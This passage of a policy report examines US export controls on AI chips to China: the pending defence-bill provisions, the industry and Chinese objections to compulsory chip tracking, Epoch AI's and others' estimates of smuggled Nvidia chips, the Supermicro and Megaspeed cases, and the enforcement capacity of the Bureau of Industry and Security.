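Those factories still depend on foreign machines, some of which only a few Dutch, Japanese and American firms can make. A machine adds to China's computing power for years, and spare parts and servicing keep it running. Its contribution is hard to express in H100-equivalents because it depends on how many working chips the factory gets from the machine and how many of those go into AI. Inspectors could find out whether a machine had moved to a forbidden factory, but they would find no violation if a Dutch company lawfully sold one to a permitted Chinese buyer.

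The MATCH Act, part of the negotiated defence bill, would press allied governments to restrict more of these sales. Negotiators softened it, but Shepardson and Freifeld cite Chris McGuire, the former White House official, as saying it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that companies are currently allowed to send to China. This could affect machines built in Europe or Japan, because many contain American parts or software.

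Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for "extremely selective" controls because broad ones push other countries to develop their own technology. China's falling dependence on Nvidia fits his argument, but Beijing also had its own reasons to support local chipmakers. Restrictions on chipmaking tools partly address Huang's concern because they slow the factories that would make substitutes for foreign chips. Over a longer period, they could also encourage China to build its own tools.

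### What the defence bill would change

The bill had not passed when its negotiated text came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote within days. The bill would also need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in individual licences. Mast introduced it in December 2025, after Trump allowed H200 sales, and his committee approved it in January by 42 votes to 2 (Roll Call, 2026). Under the January version, the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would have 30 days to review and possibly block a licence (Reuters, *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*, 2026). The draft covered any chip at least as capable as an H20 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval*, 2025).

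Mast modelled the procedure on the reviews of foreign arms sales that Congress has carried out since 1976. The precedent is mixed because a president can veto a resolution blocking an arms sale, as Trump did in 2019. If the chip version has the same weakness, its main effect may be to tell two committees who the buyer is while there is still time to ask questions. Their staff might then check details such as New Matrix's address.

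The November rule already does much of what the bill's remote-access provision would require. But BIS can suspend or withdraw its own rules, as it did with the ownership rule, whereas only Congress could remove a requirement written into law. Legislation would therefore make the policy harder to trade away in negotiations with China, but it wouldn't determine how many licences BIS grants. The H200, for example, also needs a licence, and BIS approved hundreds of thousands of the chips.

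### The reply: somebody has to check

A licence condition works only if someone can check whether the buyer is complying. The H200 rule leaves the Chinese purchaser to screen its own customers. US officials can examine the shipments at least once, because the chips pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on their value. After that, officials depend largely on what the buyer tells them.

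The remote-access rule has a similar weakness because it depends on the exporter knowing whom a data centre will serve. In the whisky importer's case, Nvidia supplied RiCloud, RiCloud agreed to lease the servers to the importer, and the importer may have customers of its own. Cloud companies can more easily see who is using their chips, but US law can prevent them from giving customer records to the government. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

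Tighter rules can also increase smuggling. In the months after the H20 restriction began in April 2025, smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion of chips into China, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Lawful H20 imports had averaged about the same amount per quarter, assuming roughly five quarters of steady sales. Some of that smuggling would have happened anyway, and the buyers of smuggled chips may have differed from the buyers of lawful H20s. Even so, the black market may have replaced much of the computing power that the restriction removed.

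Supporters of stricter rules may agree with all of this. Mast, who wants Congress to review licences, also backs the Chip Security Act because he wants confidence that exported chips won't reach the Chinese military, the House Foreign Affairs Committee says. It is harder to tell whether stricter rules or policing would help with a particular flow of goods.

| Flow | Could chip tracking reveal it? | What could stop it? |
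|---|---|---|
| A licensed buyer secretly resells its chips | Yes, if checks continue after delivery | Enforcing the licence |
| A licensed buyer uses its chips for military work | No, because the chips are where they should be | Refusing the licence, or inspecting how the buyer uses them |
| A data centre abroad rents chips to a Chinese company | Only with the operator's customer records | The remote-access rule, once in effect |
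| A Chinese-owned firm buys chips in California | It would show the buyer, but not always the buyer's owners | A rule based on ownership |
| An ally sells chipmaking tools to a permitted Chinese factory | No | A new rule, from the ally or the United States |

Megaspeed may have been involved in more than one of these flows. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A tracking system might have exposed the gap of 50,000 much sooner. But it would have shown the other 86,000 where they were supposed to be, including any that Chinese companies were renting, which was generally lawful before the November rule.

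## The case against compulsory chip tracking

A tracking system might have exposed Megaspeed's missing chips sooner, but leading US technology trade groups don't want Congress to require one. The Chip Security Act, part of the negotiated defence bill, would make companies verify where exported AI chips are. As the bill stood in November 2026, they could do this through inspections, formal statements from companies, or signals that each chip sends when it comes online. That description comes from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

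The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, objects that the technology is unproven and costly and would damage trust in American chips. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group for hardware, software and cloud companies, expects Chinese chipmakers to win the customers who leave. Nvidia's published argument is mainly about security. China's government also objects, for different reasons.

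### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against hardware controls that would let someone disable a chip remotely without the owner's consent. Nvidia calls such controls a gift to hackers and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip from 1993 that gave the US government a way to decrypt users' messages. Researchers found flaws that could have let attackers tamper with the system, and Nvidia argues that the mere existence of the backdoor made people distrust the system.

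A location check requires much less control over a chip than a kill switch does. The chip, or the server around it, sends a message, and a person decides how to respond. If the message is late or false, the chip keeps computing. A kill switch stops the chip on an outside command or prevents it from running without authorization. An attacker could use a compromised location system to find chips or fake their positions, but could use a compromised kill switch to shut them down. Nvidia says CT scanners and air-traffic radar use its chips, so shutting them down could endanger lives.

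Location reporting still carries some risk. It gives attackers more software to probe, and a list of the world's large AI data centres would interest spies. A draft of the bill discussed in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* tried to limit these risks. It exempted consumer hardware and required the commerce secretary to ensure the mechanisms created no exploitable weaknesses. It also prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and postponed remote slowing of chips until after a feasibility study.

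That draft answers most of Nvidia's published argument. Nvidia accepts "find my phone" features because they are optional and the user controls them, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether tracking should be compulsory.

Critics have some reason to fear that a reporting rule would grow into something stronger. According to ITI, by March 2026 the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification", which would cover the tasks that chips are running. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, also plans to introduce a stricter one in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would be close to giving the chip an off switch, since it couldn't connect without permission.

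### Whether the technology is ready

John Neuffer, chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), said in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) that the association's members could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Industry critics also point out that some data centres have no internet connection, so a chip there could never send its signal. A laboratory demonstration shows little about how a system would cope with millions of chips, some of them held by people trying to fool it.

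The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill doesn't require any particular technology. Offline sites could use periodic audits instead. An August 2025 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have limited the requirement to technology that was "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law took effect.

However, if this flexibility lets a company comply by signing a statement about where its chips are, smugglers could forge that statement as they already forge other documents. Inspections and signals would add evidence that doesn't depend on the buyer's word, but they cost more and raise the technical doubts.

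Foster says Nvidia has privately been less doubtful than the SIA. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that "they never put anything in writing", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

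This is one sponsor's recollection of private conversations, so it is weak evidence on its own. It is plausible, though, because Nvidia has already built software that does some of what chip tracking requires. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling.

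Foster and the SIA may also be talking about different things. The SIA objects to mechanisms on the chip itself, while the Nvidia staff may have had in mind software or one of the bill's easier options. Engineers can also be sure that a chip can report its location but unsure whether a smuggler could fake the report. Foster said he hadn't asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily, a question that might have revealed such doubts. The bill's lead sponsors concede that smugglers might defeat the tools. They wrote that "no tool is foolproof" in a March 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026).

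### What it might cost

The SIA calls the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven" but gives no cost figure. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026), which estimates the cost of bills, did not count the security mechanisms as a mandate on business, because exporters of advanced chips already need a licence and have no presumption of getting one. This legal classification does not establish what the mechanisms would cost to build.

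CBO did count a requirement to give the Commerce Department information on request. The requirement would apply to companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a licence. CBO expected these companies to have the information readily available and the cost to be limited.

Tracking is unlikely to be prohibitively expensive relative to the price of AI chips. If a manufacturer spent $200 million developing a location system and spread the cost over a million chips, it would add $200 to each, or 0.4% of the price of a $50,000 chip. Inspections could cost more because somebody has to travel to each site, but one visit can cover thousands of chips.

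Delay could cost more than either. The August 2025 amendment gave the commerce secretary a year to start requiring the mechanism, and after that companies could not legally export a chip without one. Designing a new chip usually takes longer than a year, so companies would probably have had to rely on software for the first models. If the software wasn't ready, they would have lost export sales until it was.

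### Customers' trust and lost sales

Mike Flynn of ITI makes the commercial objection in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He argues that a mandate would make Washington appear to be tightening its control over American AI products. Some countries are already replacing US software with open-source alternatives, and others have banned their governments from using certain US products. Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free", and customers would have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that seemed more private. ITI (2025) had made the same prediction to Congress in September 2025 and asked for a study of location verification instead of a mandate.

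Flynn calls the existing worries about US technology "unfounded" and accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are. He therefore objects mostly to how compulsory tracking would look to foreign buyers. Appearances can still reduce sales, since a buyer may act on a mistaken fear.

Supporters predict the opposite. According to NBC News, six companies told congressional leaders in June 2026 that verification would reassure chipmakers and their customers that they were obeying the rules, which would increase sales and speed up export approvals. But OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) describes the six as technology-tracking firms, so they would probably gain business from a mandate. Cotton and his co-sponsor also told Lutnick that anti-diversion methods could open new markets.

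There is little evidence for either prediction. There seem to be no sales figures comparing tracked AI chips with untracked ones, and Flynn's examples concern software that governments rejected for other reasons. A fall in Nvidia's sales after a mandate wouldn't prove much either, because its share of the Chinese market had already fallen sharply by 2025, when no law required tracking.

Supply also limits how many customers could switch to Chinese chips. Companies have asked to send millions of chips to China, which suggests that Chinese factories weren't meeting demand at home and would have had few good chips to spare for a data centre in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. The objection could be stronger in five years as China's production grows. Fleet Intelligence could provide evidence sooner. If many foreign customers choose to run it, they are probably not very worried about location software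 itself, though they might still resent being forced to use it.

### China's objections

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip and told it to explain "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting materials. The United States had let Nvidia resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

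The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), it also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions on exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Neither Tang nor Xinhua reports any technical evidence that the H20 could do what the regulator feared.

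The regulator's claim conflicts with the SIA's, because Beijing treated the technology as mature, while American chip companies call it untested. But the regulator relied on American experts, so its claim doesn't independently support Foster. Chinese officials also had a reason to exaggerate the danger, because they want local companies to buy Chinese chips.

Any government would dislike a foreign power learning where its large computers are. This worry applies even to chips that are in China lawfully and could never be switched off remotely. Beijing could respond to a tracking law by refusing to let the chips in, as it has largely done with H200s. Nvidia would lose those sales, but many of the bill's supporters don't want China to have the chips anyway.

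China's embassy in Washington made a broader complaint when it condemned the defence-bill plan in July 2026. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, said that supply chains result from market forces and companies' choices, and told the United States to stop "politicising" trade, Chow reported. This is an objection to export controls in general, so it gives people who accept the controls little reason to oppose location checks, which only help to enforce existing limits.

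### Leaving the checks to sellers

ITI would rather Congress gave BIS more money and staff. Chip companies point to the checks they already make, which require no change to the chip. A company can look into who will use the goods before a sale, visit the buyer's sites afterwards, and put buyers it distrusts on a do-not-ship list.

Such checks do stop some deals. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House committees on 2 December 2026 that the company had blocked several prospective deals involving the server maker Supermicro after looking into who would buy the servers (Bot Mutiny, *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block*, 2026). A company can also act sooner than a government. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025, but the Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List until November 2026 (Stanciuc, *US blacklists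 Megaspeed*, 2026).

The Megaspeed case also shows that a seller may learn little from a visit. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's staff inspect certain boxes (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). Nvidia could stop selling to Megaspeed, but it couldn't make the company open them.

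Huang had sounded more confident five weeks earlier, when he said in an interview that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips (ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*, 2026). But a count of deployed chips leaves out any still in boxes or already gone elsewhere, so it doesn't explain the gap between Megaspeed's reported imports and what Nvidia found.

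The do-not-ship list also did not cut Megaspeed off completely. Bloomberg found that the company imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). At $50,000 a chip, that would be nearly 16,000 chips. Some may have been ordered before the ban, but it is hard for an outsider to tell because accounts variously date the ban to June, July and October 2025. A private list has no official publication date, so it is hard to judge how well the seller enforced it.

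A deeper problem is that, according to Huang's testimony as reported by Oreskovic, diversion probably happens several customers down the chain. Nvidia usually sells chips to server makers, which sell finished computers to data-centre companies such as Megaspeed, so anyone who buys from Megaspeed is already three customers away from Nvidia. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Huang admitted that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips but maintained that his company had complied with export controls.

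Both statements may be true, and together they are a fair defence of Nvidia's conduct. But they are a poor argument for relying on Nvidia's checks, which work best on its direct customers. A location signal would come from the chip itself, no matter how many companies had resold it.

Nvidia's judgement of the risk has also changed. FDD, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, notes in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) that Nvidia had earlier dismissed reports of chip smuggling to China as "tall tales". FDD called the smuggling charges of March 2026 evidence of a "clear failure" of self-policing. Dent's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026) states that in October US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. But FDD agrees with ITI that BIS needs more resources.

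Sellers' checks and location signals could also support each other. A chip in a sealed box can't send a signal, so tracking alone wouldn't have revealed what Megaspeed was hiding. But if Nvidia had known which of the chips it supplied had never come online, its staff could have brought a list of their serial numbers and asked to see those chips first.

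## How many AI chips have been smuggled into China

The case for compulsory tracking depends partly on how many chips are smuggled, and nobody has been able to count them. In the most detailed estimate, published in April 2026, Epoch AI calculated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. A total of 660,000 would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, or roughly as much as Elon Musk's xAI had. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

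Epoch estimated the same total in two ways, one based on chips that left the lawful supply chain outside China (diversion) and the other on chips on sale inside China (resale). Every smuggled chip passes through both steps, so the two totals should roughly agree. This includes chips that a Chinese company smuggles for itself through a foreign shell company, because Epoch counts the transfer from the shell to its owner as a resale.

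### From known cases to a total

The diversion estimate starts with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and journalists' investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch left out attempts known to have failed. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. Almost 90% of the computing power comes from two cases, one involving servers made by the US company Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the other involving chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres (111,000).

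Epoch then reduces these figures, because some of the chips may never have reached China. It assumes smugglers diverted between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also subtracts about a fifth for false or exaggerated allegations. Finally, to account for undetected smuggling, it divides by the share it thinks investigators and journalists have detected.

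In a simplified version of this calculation, the middle of the range for the two big cases plus the small cases in full comes to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. The last step, removing a fifth, leaves roughly 150,000 that are both known about and likely to have arrived.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
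| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch's full diversion model gives similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The totals in the table vary eightfold even though they all use the same evidence about individual cases.

Epoch's page gives two ranges for the detected share. The main text gives 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, while a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The model probably uses the note's range, because a lognormal distribution, which researchers often use for uncertain quantities like this, has a median of 24.5% when its 90% range is 10% to 60%. Both ranges start at 10%, so the discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate.

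The median is an educated guess. Epoch drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) because catching one offender can expose years of earlier deals. These seem better comparisons than drug smuggling, since a server company keeps invoices for everything it sold. But tax authorities have a return from nearly every taxpayer, and BIS gets nothing similar when a foreign reseller passes on a server, so the true detection rate could be well below 25%.

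Detection here includes discoveries by journalists, and it often comes after the chips have gone. A detection rate of 80% would therefore mean that most smuggling had eventually led to an investigation or a news story, not that officials were stopping most of it. At 10%, nine-tenths of the smuggled computing power would have moved without any public trace, and the charge that regulators neglect shipments would be much more serious.

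### Estimating from the black market

For the resale estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, a method it took from Grunewald and Fist. It assumed that 38 to 150 dealers were active in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Some buyers import chips without using a dealer, so Epoch assumed that dealers handle about 82% of the trade. Adjusting for that raises this illustrative total to nearly 150,000 chips for the year.

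Fewer reporters counted sellers in 2025, so Epoch widened the model's range for that year to between 20 and 200 sellers. It also allowed for much bigger dealers between April and July, when the US was restricting Nvidia's H20. The Financial Times had reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. The resale model's median for both years together is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

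Reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise and reporters can interview them. That makes this market easier to study than most black markets, though dealers may exaggerate to win customers. The online listings that Grunewald and Fist collected are good evidence that the market exists, but they are a poor basis for estimating its size. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for individual cards. If those averages held across all 57 server listings and 75 card listings, the total would be almost 100,000 chips. But some listings are probably fake, several sellers may be offering the same shipment, and large deals are unlikely to appear online at all.

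Epoch combined its two models by repeatedly drawing a random total from each and taking a weighted average. It gave the diversion model more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median, 660,000, is still closer to the resale figure because both models allow for a small chance of a very large total, and one very large draw raises an average more than one small draw lowers it.

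Averaging also narrows the final range, because the two models seldom both produce an extreme total in the same draw. The lower limit of 290,000 is therefore higher than either model's own. This narrowing is justified only if the two models' errors are unrelated, but both models rely on many of the same news investigations, and five of the 12 diversion cases are also on the resale list. If the journalists were misled, both models would be wrong in the same direction. A cautious reader might therefore put the lower limit nearer 200,000.

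### How the other estimates compare

The think tank CNAS published the first of the three estimates, by Grunewald and Fist, in June 2025. They put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. They modelled smuggling through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and through cloud companies that act as fronts and buy in bulk.

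*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, added an estimate for 2025. Its total was 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of roughly 194,000 to 1.3 million. The table shows the medians, using Epoch's conversion of the CNAS figure. Epoch's yearly medians don't add up exactly to its total because the distributions are skewed.

| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
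|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, adapted from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more over the type of chip than over the number. Epoch estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, about 23% more than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined, but its total in H100-equivalents is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed a smaller share. ChinaTalk also counted each of the CNAS chips for 2024 as one H100, although the CNAS model included many older and weaker A100s. With Epoch's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would fall to about 415,000 H100-equivalents.

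The overlap between the three ranges is weaker confirmation than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used the CNAS method for half of its estimate. A single news story can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case in March 2026.

Earlier forecasts were much lower. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would enter China that year. The same researchers gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 in 2024, and their later median estimate for that year was 11 times that. The trade itself probably grew quickly. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before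 the US tightened its rules in October 2023, but industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024.

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of the total inside China. ChinaTalk's is only 16% of China's total, partly because that total includes about a million H100-equivalents rented in other countries. ChinaTalk also doubts how useful smuggled chips are in very large clusters, because Nvidia wouldn't repair them.

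### What prosecutors allege and what defendants have admitted

The largest case rests on an indictment from March 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. News reports identify the manufacturer as Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of the servers went to China without the required licences between late April and mid-May 2025.

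The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 bought, though many accounts treat all of it as smuggled. At Epoch's conversion rate, $510 million is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the number Epoch lists. Epoch has some grounds for assuming more, because prosecutors also say most of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China.

In May, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Company-1 was OBON, a Bangkok firm involved in Thailand's national AI programme, and that Alibaba was one of several final customers (The Star, *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). Quartz (2026) notes that the indictment names neither company and that US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing. Alibaba denied having any business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its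 data centres.

Ting-Wei Sun, a broker and one of the three men originally charged, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office, is a fugitive. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish the other men's guilt or how many servers reached China.

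Epoch's list contains one other case with a plea deal, involving the company Hao Global and 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Those chips account for less than 1% of the computing power on the list. Most of the rest comes from accusations that no court has tested.

The Megaspeed figure is the gap, described earlier, between the company's reported imports and the chips that Nvidia counted. It did not come from a court. The charges of 8 December 2026 that link Megaspeed to smuggling came in a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one. It added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, to the Supermicro case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors say he paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China.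 *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that one alleged customer was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, but the indictment alleges that it "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology, according to an AP report in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Megaspeed has said it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". Jensen Huang told lawmakers the week before that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Shao is thought to be in China, so the claims against him may never be tested at trial.

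A September study by C4ADS (2026) relies on documents instead of accusations, and its numbers are far smaller. In about six months of Chinese government records, it found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million in total, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At $50,000 a chip, those shipments would contain about 270 chips.

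C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in documents, which would leave out disguised shipments. The average shipment was worth only $268,000, so the study mostly shows small-scale trade, which prosecutors may think too minor to pursue. The study neither confirms nor contradicts a total in the hundreds of thousands of chips.

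### Whether Epoch counted some chips twice

Epoch listed Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases because Company-1 and Megaspeed appeared to be different firms. Their reported suppliers also differed, with Megaspeed supplied by Nvidia and Aivres, the California server maker. The December indictment casts doubt on whether the suppliers were different.

According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which was written with AI tools, the server manufacturer put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers through another company, knowing that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Megaspeed may therefore have been getting Supermicro servers after all.

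That alone wouldn't make Epoch count a chip twice, because the chip would have to be both among Company-1's purchases and among those missing from Megaspeed's sites. The intermediary in the alleged order was Japanese, while Company-1 is in Southeast Asia, so these servers were probably not part of the $2.5 billion. If they went straight to China, they wouldn't be in Megaspeed's import records either, so they wouldn't be on Epoch's list at all. For a chip to be counted twice, Company-1 would have had to pass servers to Megaspeed, which then imported them under its own name and lost track of them or sent them on. The orders that Inquisitr describes don't involve such a transfer.

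The possible error from double counting is also limited. If all 1,000 servers had been counted twice, and each held eight Blackwell chips, the excess would be about 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the list. In the most extreme case, where every missing Megaspeed chip was also a Company-1 chip, the simplified total would fall from about 600,000 to 430,000, assuming a detected share of 25%. Epoch's final estimate would fall by less, because the resale model doesn't use the Megaspeed figure.

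The new charges could also justify a higher estimate. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips had reached China, which an official accusation of diversion makes less likely. If all 50,000 reached China, the simplified total would rise to about 790,000. But the charges concern Supermicro servers, while many of the missing chips may have come from Aivres, and some could have been in the boxes that Megaspeed wouldn't let Nvidia open. On balance, the indictment probably gives slightly more reason to raise Epoch's figure than to lower it.

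The same chips can be on both the diversion and the resale lists without inflating Epoch's total, because Epoch averages its two models instead of adding them. For example, some of the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in mid-2025 were probably Supermicro servers from the same alleged scheme.

### What would narrow the range

Investigators could settle the question of double counting by comparing the serial numbers on Company-1's orders with those on Megaspeed's imports, and then checking which of the missing chips Nvidia or anyone else has seen since. Prosecutors say $510 million of the servers went to China, and Liaw's trial may also produce shipping records for the rest, worth roughly $2 billion. A complete count of chips outside China would be better still, but nobody has the records or access to do one.

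None of this would show how much smuggling remains undetected. One way to estimate that comes from biologists, who estimate animal populations by marking and releasing some animals, then checking how many animals in a later catch are marked. Suppose reporters had found ten smuggling networks and prosecutors eight, with four on both lists. Prosecutors would have found 40% of the reporters' networks. If they had also found 40% of all networks, their eight would imply a total of about 20. The method assumes that the two groups searched independently, but prosecutors read the news and big networks are easier for everybody to find, both of which would make the estimate too low. Even so, the estimate would be based on data about chip smuggling rather than tax evasion.

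Customs records are another source of evidence that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 comparison in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce such a gap because smugglers have to deceive officials in Malaysia but have less reason to deceive those in China, where the trade in these chips is legal. At the prices Epoch used for the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the $3.2 billion gap would represent 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents.

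Such gaps also have innocent causes. Two customs services may classify the same machine differently or disagree about which country it came from, and many servers contain no AI chips. Some of the gap may be chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia, so adding it to the known cases could count those chips twice. But if smuggled AI servers explain most of the gap, this one route would account for more than half of Epoch's lower limit of 290,000, and the lowest totals would look unlikely.

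Records from Chinese buyers could show which chips had arrived. In April 2026 a Chinese AI company disclosed $92 million of servers with banned Nvidia chips (Lin and Hawkins, 2026, *China AI Firm Discloses $92 Million of Banned Nvidia Chip Servers*). At $50,000 a chip, that would be about 1,800 chips. Companies' plans are weaker evidence, because a company may never get the chips it plans to install. Quartz cites Chinese companies' plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts.

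Black-market prices would give a quicker signal. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that they weren't scarce. Epoch puts black-market prices at up to twice what the server maker charges. If demand stayed steady, a price jump after a big arrest would probably mean that investigators had cut off a large part of the supply, while little change would probably mean that other smugglers had replaced the lost chips.

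## What the US export control agency can inspect

In mid-2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency responsible for finding smuggled chips, had about 150 criminal investigators and 12 officers stationed abroad. Its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work typically handle 6 to 10. With this workload, BIS would miss shipments even if finding them were its leaders' only concern. To show neglect, critics would need evidence that BIS or Congress chose to put money and people elsewhere.

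### Where the new posts went

In a June 2025 review, GAO found that BIS's funding rose by 104% between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, or 52% after inflation. Over the same period, enforcement posts rose from 171 to 247, while licensing posts went from 217 to 218. Licence applications grew by 53% between 2013 and 2023, so the annual number of applications per licensing post rose from about 114 to about 174.

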